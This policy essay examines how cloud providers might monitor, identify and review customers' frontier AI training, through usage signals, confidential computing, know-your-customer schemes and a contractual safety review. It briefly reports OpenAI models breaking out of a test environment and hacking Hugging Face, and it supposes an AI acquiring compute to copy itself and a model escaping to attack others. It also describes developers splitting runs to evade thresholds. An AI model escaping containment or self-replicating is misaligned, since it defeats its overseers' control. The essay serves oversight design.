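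For honest customers, the blurred line between training and serving may be a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates many attempts at a task before the developer's software updates the weights. During those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers users. A classifier built on the long first phase of training might miss a later phase that gives the model its most dangerous skills.

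Spreading training across several providers also weakens each one's view, since Amazon's records leave out whatever Anthropic does on Google's or SpaceX's chips.

### What stays hidden without the customer's help

A cloud provider can't tell from these signals what a model has learned. It can see how much data a customer has stored, but a file of novels and a file of virus genomes may be the same size, and encryption makes both unreadable. Biden's executive order set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a provider couldn't have confirmed from its billing or power records whether a customer's model was one of them.

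Safety tests are just as hard to recognise. When Anthropic tests whether an unfinished Claude model could help someone make a biological weapon, the model receives questions and produces answers. From the power and network readings, the test would look like any other small job that runs a model. Amazon wouldn't know what the questions were or how experts judged the answers. If Amazon saw no sign of a test, it couldn't infer that Anthropic had skipped it, because Anthropic might have run it on another company's cloud.

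The model's abilities are the hardest thing to establish, because they appear only when someone uses the model skilfully. Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best available proxy for ability before a model is deployed, because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. But they find that the link has weakened. Developers now make models more capable by letting them reason for longer when they answer, training them on text that other models wrote, and having them learn from their own attempts. Better training methods also produce the same ability with less compute.

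Two customers could therefore each use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finish with very different models, one trained heavily on finding software flaws and the other focused on translation. Amazon could correctly identify both runs as worth asking about from its estimate, but it couldn't tell from that estimate which model was more dangerous.

### Confidential computing can hide a model and prove facts about it

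Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to calculate with it. Confidential computing also protects data during the calculation, because the hardware decrypts it only inside an isolated area that the machine's operator can't read. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis of government access to cloud data, reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer this protection and let customers manage their own encryption keys. A provider could then hold a customer's entire model without being able to read it, though it would still know how many chips the customer was using and how much power they drew.

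The same hardware could let the customer prove something about the model while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer might prove that it ran a particular safety test, that the model got a particular result, or that the training did or didn't use a particular dataset. For a safety test, the process could work like this:

1. The customer and the provider agree on a test program. Each keeps its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
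2. The customer loads the program and a saved copy of the weights into the protected area.
3. The program tests the model. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the score and the fingerprints of the program and the weights.
4. The provider checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, and checks that the program's fingerprint matches the agreed one.

The provider would learn the score without seeing the weights or the model's answers. But it would also need to know that the customer had tested the model from the training run. Otherwise the customer could test a weaker model and prove that that one was safe. The training job would have to produce signed fingerprints of the weights as it saved them, so that the provider could match one to the tested model.

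A valid proof of a test's result would also be of little use if the test were poor. Automatic scoring works better for multiple-choice questions than for a study in which experts judge whether a model has helped amateurs in a laboratory. The program might also fail to bring out the model's full ability.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these proofs in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on applying them to training than to finished models. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the customer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

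Physical attacks on the hardware, which Habryka raised in the argument over Anthropic's security, threaten secrecy more than they threaten this kind of proof. The cloud company has the physical access that would help someone steal the weights, while the customer, which would have the stronger motive to forge a good test result, usually lacks that access. But a government that relied on the proof would also have to consider whether a cloud company that owned shares in the customer might help with a forgery.

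### Privacy, and what the US government could compel

A developer could reasonably object even to monitoring that never touches its files. The network records that Jiang and colleagues used revealed how customers divided their models among chips, which a rival might want to know. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. Heim and colleagues accept that some usage data could expose details of a customer's work, and want providers' terms to state clearly how they collect, store and use such data. A monthly total of chip-hours carries much less of this risk than a detailed power recording from every chip.

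American constitutional law would also limit any monitoring that the government ordered. Lu concludes that the government could probably require cloud companies to report usage data, but would face serious challenges if it required them to open encrypted content.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't ordinarily apply to a company that searches for its own reasons, but it can if the company acts as the government's agent. Lu compares this with the law on images of child sexual abuse. Online companies must report such images when they find them, but the law doesn't require them to search, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily aren't government agents. A law that made Amazon inspect its customers' training data would differ because it would require a search that Amazon doesn't now do for its own purposes.

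The customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encryption supports one, much as a lock does for a briefcase. Some scholars, including Orin Kerr in 2001, have argued that encryption can't create such an expectation, and the courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud. The customer's case is much weaker for usage data. The Supreme Court has held that the telephone numbers a person dials aren't protected, because the caller passes them to the telephone company in the ordinary course of business. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased computing similarly.

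The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts often allow rules that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A rule that made Amazon report whether a customer's model could be used maliciously would require a judgement, so courts might examine it more strictly. Lu thinks that forcing a cloud company to write software to defeat its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. That question arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but it remains open because the FBI found another way in before the courts resolved it.

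This argument is strong against a law requiring cloud companies to build a way into every customer's data, but much weaker against a review that the customer accepts by contract. The Constitution restricts the government, and under Lu's analysis Anthropic could still agree to show Amazon its test results. Courts are divided on whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent to a search, partly because many people never read them. That doubt would hardly apply to a clause that Anthropic's lawyers had negotiated.

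Lu proposes limiting government reporting to objective usage and transaction data, most of which providers already have. She acknowledges that the data easiest to measure may not be the most closely related to risk. Usage data would let Google notice that a start-up with no safety framework had begun a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and ask which tests it planned, but Google would depend on the start-up for the answer.

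## Proposals for cloud providers to identify and report frontier customers

Cloud providers know far more about who their customers are and how much computing they use than about what their customers' models can do. Under several proposals, providers would therefore report only customers' identities and computing use, and wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe. The proposals are based on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Banks verify who a customer is and who controls it, and report suspicious behaviour to the government. Cloud providers would do much the same for anyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model.

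### From Microsoft's blueprint to a scheme for training

Microsoft made an early version of this proposal in its May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Microsoft called it KY3C, for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. The developer of a powerful model would have to know which cloud the model ran on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer, possibly the cloud provider, would have to know who was using the model. The proposal mostly concerned users of finished models rather than developers training new ones.

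Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, applied the idea to training. One of their main worries was that Chinese companies could rent American chips that they weren't allowed to buy. But they opposed a complete ban on such rentals, because American providers would lose business and the customers would be pushed towards suppliers the US government can't monitor. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer is using and can cut off access at any time, whereas the United States can't recall an exported chip.

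They proposed a threshold based on the total number of operations a customer performs. They suggested initially setting it at about the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The provider would monitor each large customer's usage and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

The government would also have to keep revising the threshold. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would use 8 to 64 times as much after three years, and a fixed threshold would cover many customers far behind the frontier. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower the threshold.

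From each customer above the threshold, the provider might collect:

- proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers
- the name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it
- the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it
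- later changes, such as a much bigger order than the project seemed to need, or signs of training from a customer that had said it would only run finished models

The provider would check the identities against government registries and keep records of the large requests it accepted and refused. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the provider would report a customer to the government only if that customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on an American sanctions or export blacklist, having close ties to a country of concern, or having unclear sources of funding. A customer that couldn't explain its funding might lose access.

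Another possible warning sign is a request for much more computing power than developers typically need for the most advanced models. A respected American laboratory planning the largest training run yet could match that description. Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to alert officials early to sudden advances, as well as to catch criminals and foreign armies.

They also saw a way to connect the checks to safety rules. If Congress made the AI companies' voluntary promises mandatory, a provider could ask a customer to confirm that it followed safe-development practices before giving it access to the chips. That would be stricter than anything in AWS's public terms. But the provider would still be relying on the customer's statement, which a developer with poor tests could make in good faith.

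### What happened when banks had to do this

Egan and Heim recount that few American banks complied with a similar duty, the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, while regulators left it unenforced from 1972 to 1985. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. A cloud company has more reason than a bank to be lenient with a big customer, because it may have only a few customers of that size and own shares in some of them. A know-your-customer rule without serious penalties would probably achieve little.

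Bank customers also learned to avoid the checks. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money among several accounts or days. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

A developer could similarly split a training run among cloud providers. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer needs 40,000 chips for three months, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it rents a cluster from a different provider each month and transfers the partly trained weights, each provider records about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold.

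Structuring, or splitting transactions to stay under a reporting threshold, is harder with chips than with cash. A customer dividing its compute among three providers would have to find a frontier-scale cluster at each, and any of them might question why an unknown customer wanted 40,000 connected chips. A rule that counted only the customer's total use at each provider would miss this customer, but a rule that also counted cluster size would catch it.

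Providers could catch more of these cases by comparing records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim therefore asked the government to publish guidance on what cloud companies may share.

KYC in banking is usually criticised for its cost, and American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much lighter burden for cloud companies, because the scheme would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Their argument is convincing as long as the threshold stays high. But a high threshold would also exclude small specialised models, and Egan and Heim acknowledged that some of these already raised concerns about biochemical weapons.

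### Four roles for a cloud provider

In 2024 Heim, this time with Fist and other colleagues, set out a broader plan in which a cloud provider would have four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its data centres and its customers' models | Google keeps thieves away from a customer's weights |
| Record keeper | Collects information on large customers and their computing, and makes it available to the government | Amazon reports who is using 100,000 chips |
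| Verifier | Checks whether a customer's account of its work is true | Microsoft compares a declared training run with its own usage records |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws computing power when a customer breaks the rules | Google refuses a cluster to a developer that the law bars from training |

Identity checks are mainly part of a provider's role as a record keeper. This role is the easiest to introduce because providers already have much of the information. A provider's ability to act as a verifier depends on what its customers let it see.

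As an enforcer, a cloud provider would act on safety judgements made by someone else. For example, a regulator might find that a developer had skipped a legally required test and order Amazon to withhold its chips. Amazon would comply without examining the model. Leaving the judgement to the regulator would also reduce Amazon's conflict of interest as a rival of, and shareholder in, its customers.

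### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

Microsoft returned to the subject on 8 December 2026 with a white paper and a blog post by its president, Brad Smith. *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) states that "frontier AI safety cannot rest with model developers alone". It names compute providers first in a list of companies that each see different risks and control different safeguards. This view of a host's role is much broader than the one in Microsoft's own safety framework.

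#### What Microsoft wants governments to require

Microsoft asks governments to expand KYC rules at several points in the AI supply chain. Providers would take "appropriate steps" to find out:

- who is obtaining frontier-scale computing power, or special access to high-risk AI capabilities
- who ultimately controls that access
- whether later activity suggests that someone has broken into the account, is evading the rules or is seriously misusing the service

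The checks would be "risk-based", which in banking means that riskier customers get closer scrutiny. The number of customers affected would depend heavily on the numerical threshold for "frontier-scale", which the paper's executive summary doesn't give.

Under Microsoft's proposal, US cloud providers would have to screen customers that develop AI on their infrastructure and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The article describes the proposal as part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by America's rivals, particularly China. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which would have to carry out the checks itself, compares the plan to the anti-money-laundering rules that banks adopted after the attacks of 11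 September 2001.

Microsoft also wants countries to agree on a common minimum for these checks, so that customers can't go where the rules are weakest. The minimum would cover owner verification, monitoring, record-keeping and "protected information sharing". If that protection extended to exchanges between competing providers, it could help with the antitrust problem and make it harder to spread a training run across three clouds.

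#### Who would examine the model

Microsoft's plan uses identity checks to address misuse by customers and testing to address the dangers of the models themselves. Developers and independent assessors would do some of the testing, and governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that the government could then halt the release of a model it considered too dangerous.

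This division of labour leaves a gap during training. If a developer spent four months training a frontier model on Azure, Microsoft would have to identify the developer and watch for suspicious activity, but the compulsory government test might not happen until the model was ready for release. A model can be dangerous before then. For example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

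Some of Microsoft's other requests could apply earlier. Microsoft wants governments to set limits on autonomous AI research, in which AI builds more capable AI without meaningful human oversight. It also wants laws that let governments respond in steps, from demanding information or tests to restricting access to computing power.

According to Constantin, Smith also thinks lawmakers should consider limiting how much computing power private companies use at the absolute frontier. A government could hardly enforce that limit without independent records of how much each company had used. The records KYC rules would produce could therefore become more important than the identity checks.

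Smith went further on CNBC, suggesting that by 2029 or 2030 a national laboratory, rather than a private company such as Microsoft or Anthropic, might need to hold the computing power for the most advanced AI. The government would then be the host and wouldn't need a cloud company to tell it who was training these models.

#### Models with open weights

Microsoft would exempt models with openly published weights from the compulsory government tests so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. According to The News International, Smith told Reuters that know-your-customer rules could give these models an extra layer of protection.

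That protection looks weak. Microsoft would check the identity of a customer training a large open-weights model from scratch on Azure, because the training would need frontier-scale computing power. But someone who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards needs very little computing power and no special access, so neither of Microsoft's triggers would obviously apply. A government could close this gap by lowering the threshold, but providers would then have to check far more customers, most of them harmless.

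#### What Microsoft promises to do itself

The white paper has a separate chapter on how Microsoft is strengthening its own efforts to prevent misuse, but the executive summary presents customer checks as something for governments to require. The summary doesn't commit Microsoft to checking who ultimately controls Azure's frontier-scale customers before a law requires it. Smith hopes for such a law in the first half of 2027.

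A reasonable argument for waiting for a law is that a provider acting alone could lose customers. Smith says that AI companies can't regulate themselves effectively while they compete for customers, according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026). If Azure alone demanded the home addresses of a start-up's owners, the start-up could move to Oracle. A law would make every American provider ask for the same information.

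The argument is weaker for the very largest customers. Microsoft negotiates their contracts individually, and adding questions about ownership and purpose would cost little compared with what the contracts are worth. Chips are also scarce enough that a serious developer is unlikely to give up a cluster to avoid answering. Microsoft could start with these customers now, and the experience would help lawmakers write a workable rule.

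### Where Amazon and Google stand

Amazon's September 2026 statement on industry safety was mainly about testing before release, and the industry-wide recommendations in Google's framework are about security. Neither text proposes that cloud providers identify or report customers that train models on their clouds.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. Egan and Heim thought a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme could help the government verify that the leading AI companies were keeping those commitments. They also suggested that large companies might have to monitor and record their own use of AI chips. Under such a rule, Google would have to record its training of Gemini as well as Anthropic's use of Google's cloud.

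The proposals for customers' training compare as follows.

| | Egan and Heim (2023) | Heim and colleagues (2024) | Microsoft (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Total operations, at first around the level of GPT-4 | Very large workloads, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more | "Frontier-scale" computing, or special access to high-risk capabilities |
| Information | Identity, owners, purpose and changes in use | Identity and computing use, plus checks on what the customer declares | Identity, ultimate control and signs of misuse |
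| Who receives it | The Commerce Department, for high-risk customers | The government | Presumably a government agency |
| What can follow | Questions, refusal or loss of access | The provider limits or withdraws computing power if the customer breaks the rules | Measures in steps, up to restrictions on computing power |

### A shell company and a well-known laboratory

Suppose a company registered in Delaware six months ago asks to rent 40,000 chips from Google for three months. It has two directors, no products and plenty of money. Five holding companies own 20% each, and a Chinese military supplier on the American export blacklist secretly controls all five.

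Google has no public duty today to trace that ownership before renting out the chips, although export law gives it a reason to ask if something looks wrong. Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, the size of the order would trigger the checks. None of the five holding companies owns as much as 25%, but the definition of a beneficial owner includes indirect ownership and substantial control. Google would therefore have to find out who owns or controls all five and ask where the money came from. If the company couldn't explain, Google could refuse the order and report it to the Commerce Department.

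A careful owner might still avoid being identified by having someone respectable pose as the investor. Government registries would help only if they recorded who actually controls a company. When Egan and Heim wrote, a new Treasury rule was about to require companies registered in the United States to report this information, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

Google would have another chance to detect the deception after training began, because the engineers might log in from unexpected countries or the company might send large amounts of data to one. Egan and Heim list both as possible warning signs, and Microsoft's check for evasion could use similar evidence. Together, these checks would make it much riskier to hide behind a shell company.

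They might also stop a customer that is itself an AI system. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that such a system could try to obtain more computing power, for instance to copy itself. If a provider required proof that every large customer was a legitimate legal entity, the system would need a human accomplice or a convincing forgery.

Suppose OpenAI trains a successor to GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's cloud, and the unfinished model is even better than Astra at breaking into well-protected computer systems. Amazon checks OpenAI's registration, directors, owners and purpose, and finds everything in order. As a shareholder, Amazon already knows the company well, and OpenAI openly says it is training a frontier model.

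The identity check works here, but it would give the same result whether the model was dangerous or harmless. Amazon could also enforce any ban on listed customers without affecting OpenAI, because OpenAI isn't on the list.

Monitoring later activity would help only if the danger became visible from outside. Amazon might notice and report the traffic if the model escaped and attacked another company from Amazon's machines. But if the model stayed in its test environment, the run would look to Amazon like ordinary training by a customer in good standing.

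The most useful thing for Amazon to report in this case would be the size of OpenAI's order. If it was much larger than developers typically need for leading models, Amazon might have to tell the Commerce Department under the 2023 scheme. Officials would then know that an unusually large training run was coming, who was behind it and whom to contact. They could ask OpenAI what its tests had found, but the duty to identify customers wouldn't oblige OpenAI to answer.

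## What a safety review of customers' training would involve

To learn whether a customer's model is dangerous, a cloud provider needs test results as well as an identity check. It also needs a contract that requires the customer to supply those results and lets the provider act on bad ones. Most of this would take ordinary contract terms and a small staff. Deciding who should do the testing is harder, because the provider often competes with the customer or owns shares in it. The most workable arrangement is probably for an independent evaluator to test the model, while the cloud provider supplies usage records and stops the training run if the evaluator withdraws its approval.

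### An illustrative customer

The following example is an illustration, and all its details are invented. Larkfield is an American start-up with little revenue and no published safety framework. It wants to rent 100,000 chips from Microsoft for 90 days to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The first 75 days are for pre-training and the last 15 for reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rent comes to:

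100,000 × 24 × 90 × $2 = $432 million

That is $4.8 million a day. Microsoft also owns 8% of Larkfield and hopes to sell the finished model on Azure.

On day 60 the model crosses a capability threshold for cyberattacks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets such a threshold at a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The best models are probably well above that level, so Larkfield's contract uses challenges that take an expert 40 hours. The model solves 35% of them on day 45 and 55% on day 60.

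### The steps of a review

Microsoft could extend its framework to Larkfield by adding a clause to the rental contract for each step.

| Step | Clause to add | Information needed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | The review covers any reservation large enough for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Number and type of chips, rental period | Capacity planners |
| Notice | The customer describes the run 60 days before it starts and reports major changes | Size, dates, kinds of training, other clouds involved | A review manager |
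| Evidence | The customer follows a named safety framework and shows that it does | Risk assessment, test plan, security measures, past incidents | Safety and security specialists, a lawyer |
| Checkpoint tests | The customer gives the tester a working copy of the model every 15 days | Saved copies without safeguards, and proof that they come from this run | Specialists in cyberattacks, biology and AI training |
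| Decision | A named panel rules within five days of a test report | Test results, security findings, the customer's reply | Senior staff with no role in sales, investments or the host's own models |
| Remedy | The host may set conditions, pause the run, refuse the next one or inform the government | What the customer has fixed, and where the saved copies are | Cloud engineers, a lawyer |
| Appeal | The customer may go to an outside panel, which rules within a week | The full record of the decision | Two or three independent experts |

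#### Before the run

The trigger for a review has to depend on what a customer reserves, because usage reveals a large run too late. Larkfield wouldn't reach 10²⁶ FLOP until day 30. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Egan and Heim's idea of setting warnings at fractions of a threshold, but a warning at the halfway point would still arrive on day 15. Microsoft could work out from the reservation alone, before the first day, that the run would almost certainly pass the threshold.

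Periodic reports would be slower still. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. Reports that frequent may be enough to enforce limits on restricted customers, but Larkfield could start and finish its training run between two of them.

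The number of reviews depends on the compute threshold the host sets for triggering one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier run, and expects only a few companies to be capable of such a run, and only once or twice a year. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would soon cover more runs than that, since Larkfield's cluster alone could complete twelve of that size in a year. To limit the number of reviews, Microsoft would have to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, or let one review cover several similar runs.

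Sixty days' notice should be easy to give, because developers reserve large clusters well in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring customers to document their planned AI projects and confirm that they comply with safety regulations before they get frontier-scale computing power. Larkfield should also have to name any other cloud it plans to use. Otherwise it could do the pre-training on Azure and move the reinforcement learning, which might add the most dangerous skills, to a provider that doesn't ask about customers' training.

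The evidence clause could be short, because AWS already has a right to check compliance. If its agreement required customers to follow a named safety framework, AWS could use that right to ask for the test results.

Larkfield would also want Microsoft to promise that its reviewers wouldn't pass Larkfield's secrets to the staff who develop Microsoft's models. Companies considering a merger often handle a similar problem with "clean teams", people who see the other side's confidential material but take no part in decisions it could improperly influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends the same arrangement for AI.

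#### Tests during the run

METR's template suggests lighter tests at points such as each doubling of effective compute and the end of each post-training phase. In a single long run, testing at each doubling leaves a large gap between tests. If the first test came at 10²⁵ FLOP, Larkfield would test on days 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48. The next doubling would fall on day 96, after the run had ended, so the crossing on day 60 might go unnoticed until the tests that follow post-training on day 90. Tests every 15 days, or every 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would catch it that day.

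Training can continue during a test, because the testers can work on a saved copy. But the model keeps improving while they work. After a week of testing, Larkfield's run would be about 12% past the point where the testers' copy was saved. The threshold therefore needs a safety margin, which should also allow for abilities the testers fail to bring out. A model in the middle of pre-training hasn't yet learned to follow instructions reliably, so testers may have to fine-tune it before they can see what it can do.

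According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and sometimes get only days. Even a few weeks is a long time in a 90-day run. If a three-week assessment started from nothing on day 60, it would end on day 81, with 90% of the training done. So the testers would have to build their tests and practise on Larkfield's earlier models before the run began.

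#### Decision, remedy and appeal

For its own models, Microsoft leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive a recommendation based on the argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. That test suits a model that is about to go on sale, but on day 60 Larkfield's model is unfinished and hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If Microsoft applied this deployment test during training, it would have to stop almost any run that crossed a threshold.

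A better question at that stage is whether Larkfield can keep the model secure while it finishes the training. Before developers build a model that crosses the cyber threshold in METR's template, the template requires them to have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Larkfield doesn't meet this requirement, because 40 of its engineers can copy the weights to machines outside the cluster.

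Microsoft would first give Larkfield five days to limit access to a handful of people, block outgoing transfers of the weights and cut the cluster's connection to the internet. Microsoft runs the network, so it could help with much of this. If Larkfield missed the deadline, Microsoft would save the model and stop the training job. It would also have to protect the saved copies, because pausing the training wouldn't remove the ability that worried the testers.

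The provider would penalize repeated failures by refusing the customer capacity for its next run. To report to the government, the provider would need the customer's consent in advance, since cloud providers promise not to disclose customers' content unless the law requires it. The customer could consent to disclosing the evaluator's finding but not the weights.

An appeal has to be quick, because a two-week pause would cost Larkfield $67 million in rent if the chips stood idle. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to quickly settle disputes over access. They also recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company withholds information without a good reason, so that it gains nothing by stalling.

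Microsoft should keep the pause during the appeal, since a dangerous model could do harm in that week. If the panel ruled for Larkfield, Microsoft could extend the rental by the days lost. Making Microsoft pay damages for every mistaken pause would be fairer to Larkfield but would discourage Microsoft from ordering any pause.

### Three ways to assign the testing

The steps would be much the same whether Larkfield vouched for its own tests, an independent evaluator certified the run, or Microsoft tested the model itself, but the costs and weaknesses would differ. The table uses Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates for evaluators, and the other two costs are guesses from the staff involved.

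| | The customer attests | An evaluator certifies | The host tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for one run | Mostly staff time, probably under $300,000 | $300,000–600,000 for a limited assessment, $1 million or more for a thorough one | Probably $1 million or more, plus a permanent team |
| Access to secrets | Nobody outside the company sees the model | The evaluator sees the model and some records, and the host sees the conclusion | The host's testers see the model and perhaps its weights |
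| Main way of failing | Careless tests produce the same statement as good ones | The evaluator is lenient with a client, or too slow | The host's commercial interests distort the result |

These fees are small compared with the rent. A million-dollar assessment would cost Larkfield the same as renting its cluster for five hours, so secrecy and delay matter more than price.

#### The customer attests that it follows a framework

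Larkfield would adopt a published framework, and a senior officer would confirm in writing, before the run and after each checkpoint, that the company had followed it. METR has released its template into the public domain, so Larkfield wouldn't have to write one from scratch. Microsoft would need a few people to read the officer's statements and judge whether the framework was good enough. They could use the 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

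This would matter because it would make the developer's public promise part of a contract. If an employee revealed that Larkfield had skipped its tests, Microsoft could treat the false statement as a material breach and suspend the service, even if it couldn't judge the model.

On day 60, though, the outcome depends on Larkfield's own testers. If they test the model thoroughly, they find that it solves 55% of the challenges, tell Microsoft and tighten security. But they may only prompt the model, without giving it hacking tools or fine-tuning it for the task, and see it solve 30%. Larkfield then states in good faith that the model is below the threshold. Microsoft receives the same statement it would get for a harmless model, and training continues.

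#### An independent evaluator certifies the run

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, evaluators spend a few weeks querying a model and largely accept what the company tells them. At the second, they work for months. They see samples of the training logs and records of computing use, can remove all the safeguards, and repeat some of the company's tests. The two highest levels involve continuous monitoring, could cost several million dollars a year, and weren't yet feasible in January 2026.

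The second level would suit Larkfield, but it can miss a training run that the company hides. As the cloud provider, Microsoft could help by giving the evaluator its own records of the cluster, which Larkfield would find hard to alter. The evaluator could then check that the tested model's training accounted for the computing power used.

The evaluator would see Larkfield's secrets, but Microsoft would learn only the conclusion, a summary of the reasons and any conditions. Evaluators could run their tests at Larkfield's offices or inside protected hardware. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software for such tests on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

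In the illustration, automated tests flag the model on day 62 and specialists confirm the result on day 67. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse when the facts behind them change, so the evaluator suspends Larkfield's certificate. Microsoft's panel sets the five-day deadline. On day 72 the evaluator inspects the new controls and restores the certificate, on condition that it tests the model every week from then on. The run finishes on time. If Larkfield had done nothing, Microsoft would have paused the run on day 72, with 80% of the training complete, so even a well-prepared evaluator would act fairly late.

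The evaluator's independence is a bigger concern. If Larkfield chooses and pays the evaluator, it can pick a more lenient one next time. Evaluators also rely on developers' goodwill for access to future models. Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay for audits, including an industry levy, but say there is too little evidence to recommend one. Cloud providers could easily collect a levy because they already bill by usage. Larkfield would use 216 million chip-hours, so one cent per chip-hour would raise about $2.2 million. That would pay for a thorough assessment, and an independent body could choose the evaluator.

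There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees in total. This shortage is another reason to set the compute trigger high, at least at first.

#### The host tests the model itself

Microsoft already has tests and specialists for its own models, so it could start sooner than a new evaluator. It could also act on the result without anyone else's permission. But Larkfield would have to give Microsoft, a competitor, working copies of an unfinished model and let it fine-tune them.

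On day 60 Microsoft's more experienced testers get the model to solve 60% of the challenges and rate the cyber risk as high. Larkfield disputes the rating. Microsoft's framework defines high cyber risk as "meaningful uplift" to the abilities of an attacker with low to medium skill, and the two companies could argue for weeks about what counts as meaningful. Microsoft might give way because it owns part of Larkfield and wants to sell the model, or hold firm because the model would compete with its own. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had made the decision on safety grounds.

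The closest public example of a host vetting a frontier AI developer is Elon Musk's account of SpaceX's deal with Anthropic in May 2026. Willison quotes Musk as writing that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff "to understand what they do to ensure Claude is good for humanity", and was then content to lease them the Colossus 1 data centre. Three months earlier, he had called the company "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*).

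Musk also said that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The condition wasn't in the press release, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. Musk didn't name any tests or thresholds, or anyone Anthropic could appeal to. One investor told Roytburg that the deal had a 20% chance of not lasting two years, mainly because Musk "can change his mind". A host's review without written criteria could make customers feel just as insecure.

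An evaluator would therefore be the best choice for a run like Larkfield's. Attestation takes so little work that a host could require it of every frontier customer, including those waiting for an evaluator. Testing by the host makes most sense as a temporary measure in an emergency, such as when a model is attacking other companies from the host's machines.

### Objections and replies

#### The host competes with the customer or owns part of it

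Providers have a large financial stake in their tenants. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. A provider with that much at stake could easily persuade itself that a bad test result was less serious than it was.

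This is a strong argument against letting the host test the model. It is weaker if an evaluator does the testing and the host only carries out the remedy under written rules. Microsoft could still delay the remedy, so the evaluator should send its finding to the government and Microsoft at the same time. A customer that suspected Microsoft of trying to hurt a competitor could appeal.

#### Frontier developers already review themselves

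Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models extensively, and a second full round of tests would take time and create more chances for leaks. Amazon could avoid most of that delay and risk by accepting existing evidence. METR's template allows lighter testing when a new model is no more capable than one that has already passed a full assessment, and a host could do the same.

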